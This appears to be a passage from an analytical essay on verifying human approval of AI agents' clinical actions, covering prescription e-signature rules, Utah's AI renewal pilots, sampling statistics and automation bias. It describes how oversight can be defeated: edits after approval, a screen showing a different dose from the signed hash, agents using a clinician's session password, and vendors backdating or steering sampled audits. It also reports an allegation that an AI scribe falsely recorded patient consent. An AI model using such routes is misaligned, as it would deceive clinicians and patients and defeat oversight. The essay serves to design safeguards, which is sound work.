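| Question | FDA, Part 11 | DEA, Part 1311 |
|---|---|---|
| What must the signer see? | Part 11 does not specify | Patient, drug, strength, form, quantity, directions and any refills allowed |
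| How does she prove her identity? | Two components, such as a user ID and password, or a biometric | Two of three factors: something she knows, a physical trait, a separate device |
| What ties her signature to the record? | A link that resists ordinary tampering | A digital signature over the prescription's required contents |
| What if the contents change after signing? | The audit trail must preserve the earlier version | The change cancels the prescription |

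Part 11 would apply if an agent prepared a case report for a clinical trial of a new blood-pressure drug. The agent could enter the readings, preferably under its own account so that the audit trail would distinguish its entries from a nurse's. An investigator would then sign with her own credentials, and the record would show her name, the time and the word "approval". The agent could not sign, because Part 11 defines an electronic signature as the equivalent of an individual's handwritten one. During a continuous session, however, the investigator needs both components of her signature only the first time she signs and can use one of them, such as her password, for the rest. This is risky because an agent working in her open session with access to a stored password might be able to supply it.

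Part 1311 does not cover lisinopril, which is not a controlled drug. But suppose the same patient takes zolpidem, a controlled sleeping pill, and the agent drafts a renewal for 10 mg instead of 5 mg. The rule allows the prescriber "or his agent" to enter the data, provided that only the prescriber signs. The DEA had human assistants such as nurses in mind when it wrote this in 2010, and it is unsettled whether software can be an "agent" in this sense. The prescriber remains responsible if a prescription prepared at her direction does not comply with the law.

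If the DEA allows software to enter the data, the vendor can either put its approval screen through the third-party audit or certification that the rule requires, or have the agent leave a draft in prescribing software that the clinic already uses for controlled drugs. The second option is probably easier. The physician would see 10 mg next to the patient's name, mark the prescription as ready and complete the two-factor login while the details stayed on the screen. If the agent changed the dose after she marked it as ready, the software would have to make her review it again.

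After the prescriber signs a prescription, nobody may alter its required contents before it reaches the pharmacy, although systems may convert them to another format. The pharmacy must also keep a digitally signed record of what it received. An investigator could then compare the prescriber's signed record with the pharmacy's and see whether an ordering interface had changed the dose.

This is weaker than the passkey procedure in one respect. Part 1311 lets a prescriber sign with her own private key, but it also lets the prescribing software apply its own digital signature after she completes the two-factor login. In that case the signature shows that the software accepted her login, so an investigator also has to trust the software. The DEA partly compensates by requiring certified software, daily analysis of the audit trail, and, for each prescriber, a monthly list of the controlled drugs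 prescribed in her name. If she discovers a prescription that she did not sign, or that differs from what she signed, she has one business day to report it.

These rules have existed since 2010, which suggests that tying an approval to an exact dose is practical. But they add work to each prescription, and nobody has shown that clinicians would accept the same burden for every agent message and chart edit.

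### Edits after approval

The simplest way to break the link is to change the action after a person approves it. Kodathala and colleagues examined how ten agent frameworks handle approvals. In four of the eight where they could measure this, software could change the action between approval and execution. By their reading, none of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

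The meaning of an approved order can also change while its text stays the same. Suppose the agent's draft reads "renew at current dose". The physician approves it when the medication list shows 10 mg, someone then corrects the list to 20 mg, and the pharmacy receives an order for 20 mg. The hash still matches because the words are identical. The approval service should replace every reference with its actual value before it computes the hash. *Agent-First Tool API* similarly saves the people and items the agent has identified along with the rest of the call.

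The clinic also has to decide which legitimate changes to an approved order require the physician to approve it again. A pharmacist may ask for 90 tablets instead of 30, or the patient's usual pharmacy may have run out. If the hash covers the quantity and the pharmacy, either change requires new approval. If it leaves out the pharmacy, the agent can redirect the order without asking the physician, which is convenient when stock is low but dangerous if the patient can't reach the new pharmacy.

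### A screen that differs from what the physician signs

A false display is more serious because the physician's signature can become evidence against her. Passkeys sign data without displaying them. If the vendor's software controls the screen and supplies the hash, it could show 10 mg while sending her phone the hash of a 20 mg order. Her signature would be valid, so the gateway would release the order and the log would contain strong cryptographic evidence that she approved 20 mg.

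Kodathala and colleagues therefore separate the claim that the physician's device signed a particular hash from the claim that she saw the corresponding order. Anyone with her public key can verify the first, but the second depends on whether the software that drew the screen displayed the order accurately. In their design, the gateway draws the screen from the stored order and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Different orders must also produce visibly different screens, so a display that cuts off a long line just before the dose would fail, even if no one intended to deceive her.

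The clinic's own EHR or the approval service should generate the approval screen, not the agent's vendor. The clinic then becomes the party that could falsify the display, but the risk is smaller if the software comes from a different company and the log stores an exact copy of what the screen showed.

### Agents that use a clinician's login

Human approval doesn't work if the agent can press the approve button in the physician's own EHR session. Gliadkovskaya (2026) reports in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* that only 17% of executives in the Imprivata survey thought existing approaches to identity were sufficient for agents without adaptation. Imprivata sells such adaptations, so the figure deserves some caution.

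The remedy is to give the agent its own account and no access to the physician's signing credential. Under the IETF draft, an access token identifies both the agent and the user it is acting for. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual proposal from an Anthropic engineer, extends this to platforms that run many agents for one customer. Each agent would have its own identifier, which the platform could never reassign to another. If identifiers were reassigned in a clinic that keeps its logs for six years, an investigator might blame the current scheduling agent for an order that a retired renewal agent had placed under the same identifier.

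An approval also covers only the final action. The lisinopril agent read the patient's medication list without approval before it proposed anything. *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* (Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina, 2026) proposes logging each time an agent opens a clinical record and linking the entry to a defined purpose, an identifiable nonhuman identity, and a responsible person or organization. In the paper's example, an agent that arranges follow-up after a hospital discharge may read appointment schedules, referrals and pending test results. If it opened unrelated records, the hospital would investigate as it would if a nurse had done so.

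This safeguard is a sensible complement to approvals, since an agent would be nearly useless if a physician had to approve every look at a chart. It also requires less than approval does. The responsible authority can be an organization, so the log might list "the clinic" where an investigator would want a person's name, and a stated purpose such as "renewal" does not establish the dose. Flores Ceballos and colleagues designed the safeguard for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that each EU country must have by August 2027, and have not tested it.

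### Approvals entered afterwards

An approval can be genuine even if it comes after the action. In an emergency, a nurse may give a drug on a doctor's spoken order, and Medicare's rules for hospitals require a practitioner to date, time and authenticate the order promptly. An agent might have a similar exception for urgent actions. The log should then mark the entry as an approval after the fact and name the person who allowed the exception. Part 11 already requires signed records to state the meaning of each signature, so this information could go there.

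A vendor could create an approval at 15:00, after a complaint, and date it 10:02. If the clinic already holds a checkpoint of the approval log from 10:10, the vendor cannot insert the earlier entry without detection. Records can also be missing. In Zhao's example, no grant survives for an email, tx-31, because the authorization server lost an hour of its records in a storage migration. The right verdict is "undecidable", even if the user writes a confirmation from memory a month later.

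Timestamps can put events in the wrong order even when no one has altered them. The DEA allows a prescribing system's clock to differ from official time by up to five minutes, but the lisinopril order left only three minutes after its approval. If the approval service's clock ran four minutes fast, the log would show an approval at 10:06 for an order that left at 10:05. The gateway's own record would establish that the approval came first if the gateway logged the physician's signature and single-use number when it checked them, before releasing the order.

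## The case for approving limits in advance and reviewing samples afterwards

A physician who approves every prescription renewal individually may do so dozens of times a day, and nearly every order will be correct. Supporters of lighter oversight argue that this wastes her time and dulls her attention, making her more likely to miss a wrong dose. Dinc and Ardic raise a similar worry that agents monitoring patients can cause alert fatigue by reporting too much. Instead, clinicians could decide in advance what the agent may do, have software enforce those limits, and review a sample of the results.

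Utah is testing this approach on real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time while it gathers evidence. One such company is Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah. In a proposal attached to the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, Doctronic says clinicians often renew drugs for chronic conditions without contacting the patient, or after a standard set of questions. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Doctronic sells the alternative, so it is not a neutral judge of the burden of renewals.

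### Grants with limits

A scoped grant permits a class of actions within stated limits. In the lisinopril example, the clinic's medical director might sign a grant like the one below, and a gateway outside the vendor's control would check each order against it.

| Limit | What the grant permits (version 3) | The 10:05 order |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with a blood pressure reading and a potassium test in the past year | Within the limit |
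| Drug | Lisinopril | Within the limit |
| Dose | The same as the current prescription in the EHR, here 10 mg | 20 mg, so the gateway refuses it |
| Quantity | Up to 90 days, once before the next visit | Within the limit |
| Period | November 1 to December 31 | Within the limit |
| Volume | No more than 50 orders awaiting review | Within the limit |

The dose limit has to be tight, since "lisinopril, up to 40 mg" would have allowed the 20 mg order. The gateway also has to read the current dose directly from the EHR, because a faulty agent could report it wrongly. Doctronic's system applies a comparable limit by checking the patient's photograph of the label against Surescripts, a national prescribing network, and passing the case to a physician if a newer prescription has a different dose. However, the vendor's own software makes this comparison.

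Each log entry should contain the grant's number, version and hash, along with the values the gateway compared. Suppose the medical director widens the grant one afternoon to allow any dose up to 20 mg, creating version 4. If the entry contained only the grant's number, a 20 mg order from that morning would look permitted. With the version and hash, an investigator can retrieve version 3 and repeat the check, if the clinic keeps old versions for as long as the entries that refer to them.

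An order can fall within a grant even if no clinician has looked at that patient, and the prescription may not show this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in the pilots goes out under a licensed physician's name, but the physician may have approved only the protocol the AI follows. The log should therefore distinguish orders that a clinician approved individually from those permitted by a grant.

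A clinic that isn't ready to approve a rule can use batch approval instead. For example, a physician could read a list of 30 renewals at noon and sign once. If the approval service arranges the orders in a Merkle tree and she signs the root, the gateway can check any one order against her signature without receiving the other 29. She still approves an exact dose for each order. This saves less time than approving a rule because she has to read all 30 lines. A long list of similar lines is also easy to skim.

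### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

Limits in advance suit some actions much better than others. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that hospitals are used to controlling who may see which data, but that the danger from an agent is what it can break. Hughes would ask whether an action is reversible, whether it touches a live system of record, and how far its effects spread before a person notices. The piece is an opinion article by an AI product leader and offers no data, but its questions are easy to apply.

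| Agent's action | What it takes to undo | Reasonable control |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a visit note for a doctor to sign | Deleting the draft | Sampling |
| Booking a colonoscopy | Rebooking, though a wrong date can delay a diagnosis | Grant and sampling |
| Renewing lisinopril at the same dose | Canceling the order before the pharmacy dispenses it, or phoning the patient afterwards | Grant, with review within hours |
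| Deleting a penicillin allergy from a chart | Restoring the entry, if nobody has prescribed penicillin in the meantime | Approval of each action |
| Changing an insulin dose | Impossible once the patient has injected it | Approval of each action |
| Sending a patient a cancer diagnosis | Impossible once the patient has read it | Approval of each action |

Many of these actions can be reversed only for a while. The clinic can cancel the lisinopril order at 10:06 with no harm done, but by evening the patient may have taken a tablet. A review the following week could only prevent further doses. Most people request a renewal before they run out, so the gateway could often hold orders for a few hours while a reviewer checks some of them.

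A volume limit also restricts how many orders an error can affect. If an agent sends 200 renewals a day and the clinic reviews them weekly, a software fault could affect 1,400 renewals before anyone looks. The limit in the example grant would stop the agent after 50 renewals.

### Utah's three stages

The Utah pilots begin by requiring approval of every prescription and relax that requirement in stages. Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs, including lisinopril, and Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the state approved three more healthcare pilots in October 2026. Nolla Health, a company in the program, uses AI to diagnose mild to moderate acne and write the first prescription for it.

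| Pilot | Review before release | Review of every case after release | Later sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | A random sample each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | A weekly sample |

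The Legion figures come from a fact sheet by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the Nolla figures come from Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The state's FAQ describes Nolla's type of pilot somewhat differently. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move on only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" (conditions, such as pregnancy, that must prevent the AI from prescribing). The final stage is a monthly audit of at least 10%.

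Acne is a cautious choice for a first prescription because Nolla's AI can order only creams and other topical treatments, which patients can stop using if their skin becomes irritated. The state excludes controlled drugs, emergency care and unstable patients from the pilots, and it asks for more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Under the FAQ's rules for pilots like Nolla's, a company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

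The record-keeping terms are looser. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to log every "decision point" and make the log available for review. The company must also send the state a monthly report listing how many renewals were accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, any complaints or known harm, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. Both its agreement and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, call for checks on "information integrity". Doctronic's agreement does not require an outside checkpoint or specify who draws the sample. It also excuses the AI from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, so the company's log may be the fullest account of why the AI renewed a drug.

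### Results from the first five months

The state published Doctronic's early results in May 2026, while physicians were still approving every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician looked at those cases. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

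The 97% figure is generous because only one of the two physicians had to be satisfied with the information the AI had gathered. In the other 3% of recommended renewals, neither was satisfied, and without review before release, those prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. In its own analyses of cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The office conceded that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system.

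The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is encouraging for ordinary cases, but if doctors disagree with each other in several cases out of a hundred, an agreement rate is too imprecise to detect a dangerous error that affects one in a thousand. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, objected in June that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to use independently. It wants evaluations to test separately whether the AI misses clinically significant problems.

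### What a run of correct cases can prove

Assume for the moment that reviewers catch every error and that each case is independent of the others. If the AI makes an error in a proportion p of all cases, the chance that n reviewed cases contain no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If reviewers find no errors in n samples, the highest error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. If the true rate were higher, they would find no errors less than 5% of the time.

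| Reviewed cases, all correct | Highest compatible error rate | Chance that a 1% error has not appeared | Chance that a 0.1% error has not appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Under 0.001% | 29% |

So even if Nolla's first 100 patients all received the right prescription, up to 3% of later patients might not. The next 400 receive their treatment before anyone reviews it, and at a 3% error rate about 12 of them would get the wrong one. That is probably tolerable if the error is a cream that may irritate the skin, but probably not if it is a double dose of a blood-pressure drug. Ruling out a 1% error rate takes 299 correct cases in a row, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Oversight of a drug can reasonably loosen once the highest error rate consistent with the record would be acceptable for that drug,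 so the number of patients required should depend on the drug.

Utah's 95% agreement threshold allows five disagreements in 100 cases, so the true disagreement rate could be about 10%, although many disagreements will not be errors. The rule against missed hard stops is stricter, but only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test it. If four of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the AI stops correctly for all four, it might still miss about half of pregnant patients. Invented patients are a better way to test how the AI handles rare conditions, and the state has outside firms stress-test the systems.

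Both simplifying assumptions unduly favor the vendor. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, an error rate of about 6% could still produce a clean record in 100 cases. Errors also tend to cluster. Doctronic's 250 patients were to cover 191 drugs, little more than one patient per drug on average, so a fault confined to lisinopril could easily have gone unseen. The state now requires 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can advance. This is a clear improvement, but if the groups follow the classes in the formulary (the agreement's list of permitted drugs), lisinopril still shares its 250 prescriptions with more than 30 other cardiovascular drugs.

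A clean record also applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Physicians judged that Doctronic's AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, and Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. A retuned system may well be better, but the earlier cases are weaker evidence about it. Regular updates are expected under the agreement, which does not require the count to start again after them. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a system after adoption with less scrutiny than the original received.

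Sampling is even weaker at finding rare faults. If the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and one is dangerously wrong, a 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of including it. If one such fault occurred every month, six months of samples would miss all of them about 53% of the time.

### What the log needs for sampling to be trustworthy

A sample can't include cases missing from the vendor's list, so the reviewer first has to match that list against an independent record. Doctronic and Nolla supply the AI and also employ or contract the physicians, so the obvious sources for an independent record are the prescribing network and the pharmacy. The list should also include refusals and cases passed to a physician, because a patient can be harmed by going without a drug. Under privacy rules, Nolla may share individual records with outside auditors only after removing identifying details, so the auditors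 would need a correlation identifier to find the same order at the pharmacy.

The vendor must also be unable to predict which cases a reviewer will select. Otherwise it could handle those cases with special care, or correct their entries before the review. One way to prevent this is to fix the list before the draw:

1. At midnight the vendor sends the regulator a checkpoint covering the day's numbered cases.
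2. The regulator then publishes a random number R, which nobody could have known before.
3. For each case number i, anyone can compute H(R || i), where H is the hash function used for the log. The case is in the sample if the result, read as a number, is divisible by ten.

About one case in ten will qualify. If case 4417 qualifies, the vendor can't change that case's entry without contradicting the checkpoint, and it can't renumber the cases to exclude it. The order of the first two steps is essential because a vendor that knew R in advance could assign harmless cases to the numbers that will be selected.

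Finally, the log should record each change of stage, with the time, the new rule, the evidence for the change, the software version, and the person who approved it. Without dated entries, an investigator might judge an order by the wrong rule, because an order with no individual approval is a violation in the first stage but normal in the second. Doctronic's rules have already changed once, and accounts of the second stage differ. The signed agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample. The log should also record any return to full review after an incident, so that anyone can check whether the AI kept sending unapproved orders afterwards.

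### Harm that later review cannot undo

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended immediately. They warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians adds that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness, and it opposes renewals without a physician's review at the time. On this view, the timing of review matters because a reviewer who asks for a potassium result a week after release may only discover harm that asking beforehand could have prevented.

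The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused the suspension, mainly because physicians were still approving every renewal. This answers concerns about the first stage but not the later ones, for which the state relies on limits. The AI cannot start a drug or change a dose, it must carry out a medical assessment each time, and it must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician. These limits depend on accurate information, but Doctronic's AI asks patients about recent laboratory tests, which they may not remember correctly. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether renewals should depend on access to the patient's existing health record, and the slides for the board list improved EHR requirements among the changes to the pilot.

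Supporters also reply that waiting for approval can cause irreversible harm. A patient who runs out of lisinopril while a renewal request sits in a physician's inbox may have dangerously high blood pressure by the time the physician reads it. This is a fair point, but its weight depends on how often approval delays treatment, which Utah has not yet measured. Until it does, the case for releasing renewals before review is strongest for drugs where a mistaken renewal does little harm within a week. The state has already removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list. Its FAQ gives no reason, but flecainide can cause dangerous heart rhythms, and a monthly sample would catch a mistaken renewal too late.

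## Does a recorded approval show that someone reviewed the action?

Approval before release prevents a mistaken prescription only if the physician checks the order. If she signs with a passkey, her signature proves that someone who could unlock her key accepted lisinopril 20 mg for this patient at 10:02. It doesn't prove that she read the dose or compared it with the medication list. Supporters of approving every action assume that physicians usually make these checks, but supporters of sampling doubt it.

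### How clinicians respond to wrong AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered evaluating its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants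 chose to consult ChatGPT. Physicians in the trial could avoid the planted errors by not consulting it, but a physician who approves an agent's orders without reading them lets any errors through.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested a task closer to an approval screen. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each accepted or rejected 21 AI recommendations for fictional patients, including 11 that were deliberately wrong. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. They also rejected about 16% of the correct recommendations.

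These figures allow a rough estimate of how much approval reduces errors. Suppose an agent drafts 10,000 orders and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers who behaved like these participants would approve 50 of the wrong orders and about 8,270 of the correct ones. The error rate would fall from 1% of drafted orders to 0.6% of approved orders, and about 1,630 correct orders would be held up.

I don't expect a real clinic to match those numbers. The participants came from a paid online panel, the researchers did not verify their credentials, and no patient was at risk. Clinicians may well be more careful with their own patients. But the AI in this study was wrong more than half the time, which should have kept people alert. Errors are harder to notice when they are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the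 images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Reviewers can also become less careful after a run of good advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share still fell from 82% to 46%, so a clinic could not rely on seniority to prevent these errors.

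The evidence from real consultations is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A classification program could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. However, this is weak evidence of whether they would have noticed a wrong dose.

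Better approval screens may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The clinic's approval screen could similarly show a red light when the dose differs from the current prescription, but physicians might then rely on the light instead of reviewing the order.

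### Alert overrides and drafted messages

Hospitals have known for decades that a click is weak evidence that someone thought about a decision. EHRs warn prescribers about allergies, interactions and unusual doses. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides are sensible because many alerts are irrelevant, but in 2014 Nanji and colleagues examined a sample of overrides from outpatient care and judged only about half of them appropriate. The log entry may not show whether the prescriber considered the alert before overriding it.

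The quickest click lets the order go ahead both when a clinician ignores the machine by overriding an alert and when they defer to it out of automation bias.

AI-drafted replies to patients are a closer parallel to an agent's orders, because a clinician has to press "send". In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians a set of drafts, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and only one physician addressed all four errors.

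Studies of live systems suggest that clinicians are choosier than this. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used EHR audit logs to follow 75 health professionals in New York for most of a year, and found they used only 19.4% of the drafts. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in other live pilots also used few drafts and edited nearly all those they sent. But a clinician may shorten a draft and soften its tone without correcting a wrong dose.

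Checking drafts also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) bases its main finding, stated in the title, on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. In New York, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so clinicians had more text to look at for no benefit.

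### Batch denials at Cigna

The best-known case of mass sign-off comes from health insurance and predates today's AI agents. Cigna, a large US insurer, built a system called PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis) that flags a claim when the patient's diagnosis is not on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for the test or treatment. A doctor employed by Cigna then signs the denial. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without opening patient files, and one said that signing 50 denials took 10 seconds.

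Individually, the denials looked normal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a letter from a Cigna medical director refusing to pay $350 for a vitamin D test on the grounds that it was not medically necessary. He appealed, and an outside reviewer eventually found the test justified. He could not have known from the letter that the same doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months, a figure that appeared only in the monthly scorecards Cigna kept on its doctors. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

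The company's sign-off records exposed the practice only when viewed together, and only after reporters obtained them. An investigator looking into the lisinopril order should therefore ask for the physician's other approvals from that morning as well as the one at 10:02.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company said PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the reviews happen after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna also disputes the 1.2-second figure. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they signed.

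Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed in March 2025. The plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of that term, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This is the closest a court has come to deciding what an approval must involve, but Drozd ruled only on whether the patients had a plausible claim, not on what Cigna's doctors did. He also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and three of the six plaintiffs.

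A fourth plaintiff left the case that August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and two remained. Later that month the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed giving the two sides until March 2027 to argue over whether the case can cover other patients. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

### The consent statements at Sharp HealthCare

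A doctor did click at Cigna, but a lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, alleges that software recorded consent that nobody had given. De Marco (2025) describes the complaint in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. Sharp began using Abridge, an AI tool that records visits and drafts the medical notes, in April 2025. The complaint alleges that Abridge automatically wrote in patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented". Jose Saucedo, the plaintiff, says he learned of the recording only when he read the notes from his July appointment. He says the clinic apologized and acknowledged that it had recorded him.

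These are allegations, and Sharp declined to comment on them. Saucedo filed the suit in late November 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. In May 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still described the allegations as claims and listed the case beside a similar one, Stewart v. Kurien. TechTarget reports that in April 2026 patients also sued two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court, alleging that they used Abridge without consent.

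If Saucedo is right, human review failed too, because clinicians normally sign the notes that such tools draft. Whoever signed his note would have missed a false sentence about a conversation they had taken part in.

The audio might show whether anyone asked Saucedo for his consent, but according to the complaint, the clinic told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion. A patient who reads the notes after two months may find the best evidence has been deleted. A safer design would have the patient or a named staff member record the consent as a separate, timestamped entry, and would not let the software that writes the note supply it.

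### Measuring review from the log

A clinic could add information to its approval log that shows how carefully people review. There are four obvious candidates.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time on screen | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the order | A physician may leave the screen open while she takes a phone call |
| Edits | Whether clinicians change drafted text | An edit may improve the wording and miss the error |
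| Rejections | Reviewers who never refuse anything | A very good agent also produces few rejections |
| Planted errors | The share of known errors that a reviewer catches | Reviewers may learn to recognize the tests |

Time on screen is the easiest evidence of review to collect. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* that it is not a valid proxy for real oversight, because a reviewer may rubber-stamp an action after a long session or review it effectively in a short one. Their article is a perspective piece without new data, but the point is sound for prescriptions, because an experienced physician can compare two doses of lisinopril in a few seconds. I would still record the time, because it can count against a claim of review. For example, someone who approves 50 insurance claims in ten seconds can't have read them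 all.

An employer can also use the same numbers to rush reviewers. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent deciding on coverage. One of those doctors, Debby Day, had been catching errors in the files, including a nurse's listing of a newborn's mother as the patient. She said that her bosses told her to work faster and put her on a performance improvement plan.

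Edits help show whether a physician reviewed a message, but not most renewals, which the physician can only accept or refuse. A physician's rejection rate is useful only when compared with the rate for similar cases. In Utah, Doctronic's reviewers initially disagreed with 9% of the renewals its AI recommended, so if a physician approved 500 similar renewals in a row, her reviews would be worth checking, though she might have had easier cases.

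Of the four measures, only planted errors test review directly. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that security staff inspect. For renewals, the approval service might occasionally show the physician an order with the wrong dose, which the gateway would block whatever she decided. The service should log a salted commitment to the test before she sees the order and reveal it afterwards. Otherwise, the clinic could claim that a real error she missed was a test, or that a test she failed was a software fault.

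The results for any one physician would be imprecise. If she caught 10 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could be from about 27% to 73%. Pooling 20 physicians with the same results would narrow the range to roughly 45% to 55%, which is precise enough to judge the approval process but not the individuals. Pooling also eases another concern of Xu and colleagues, who warn that extensive monitoring can turn into surveillance, add to clinicians' workload and encourage defensive practice. A physician who fears a bad score might refuse every slightly unusual order, and patients would wait longer for their drugs.

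### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Article 14 requires the vendor of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of this bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26(2) requires the care provider to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, take this to mean that hospitals need to train their staff in AI, and cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

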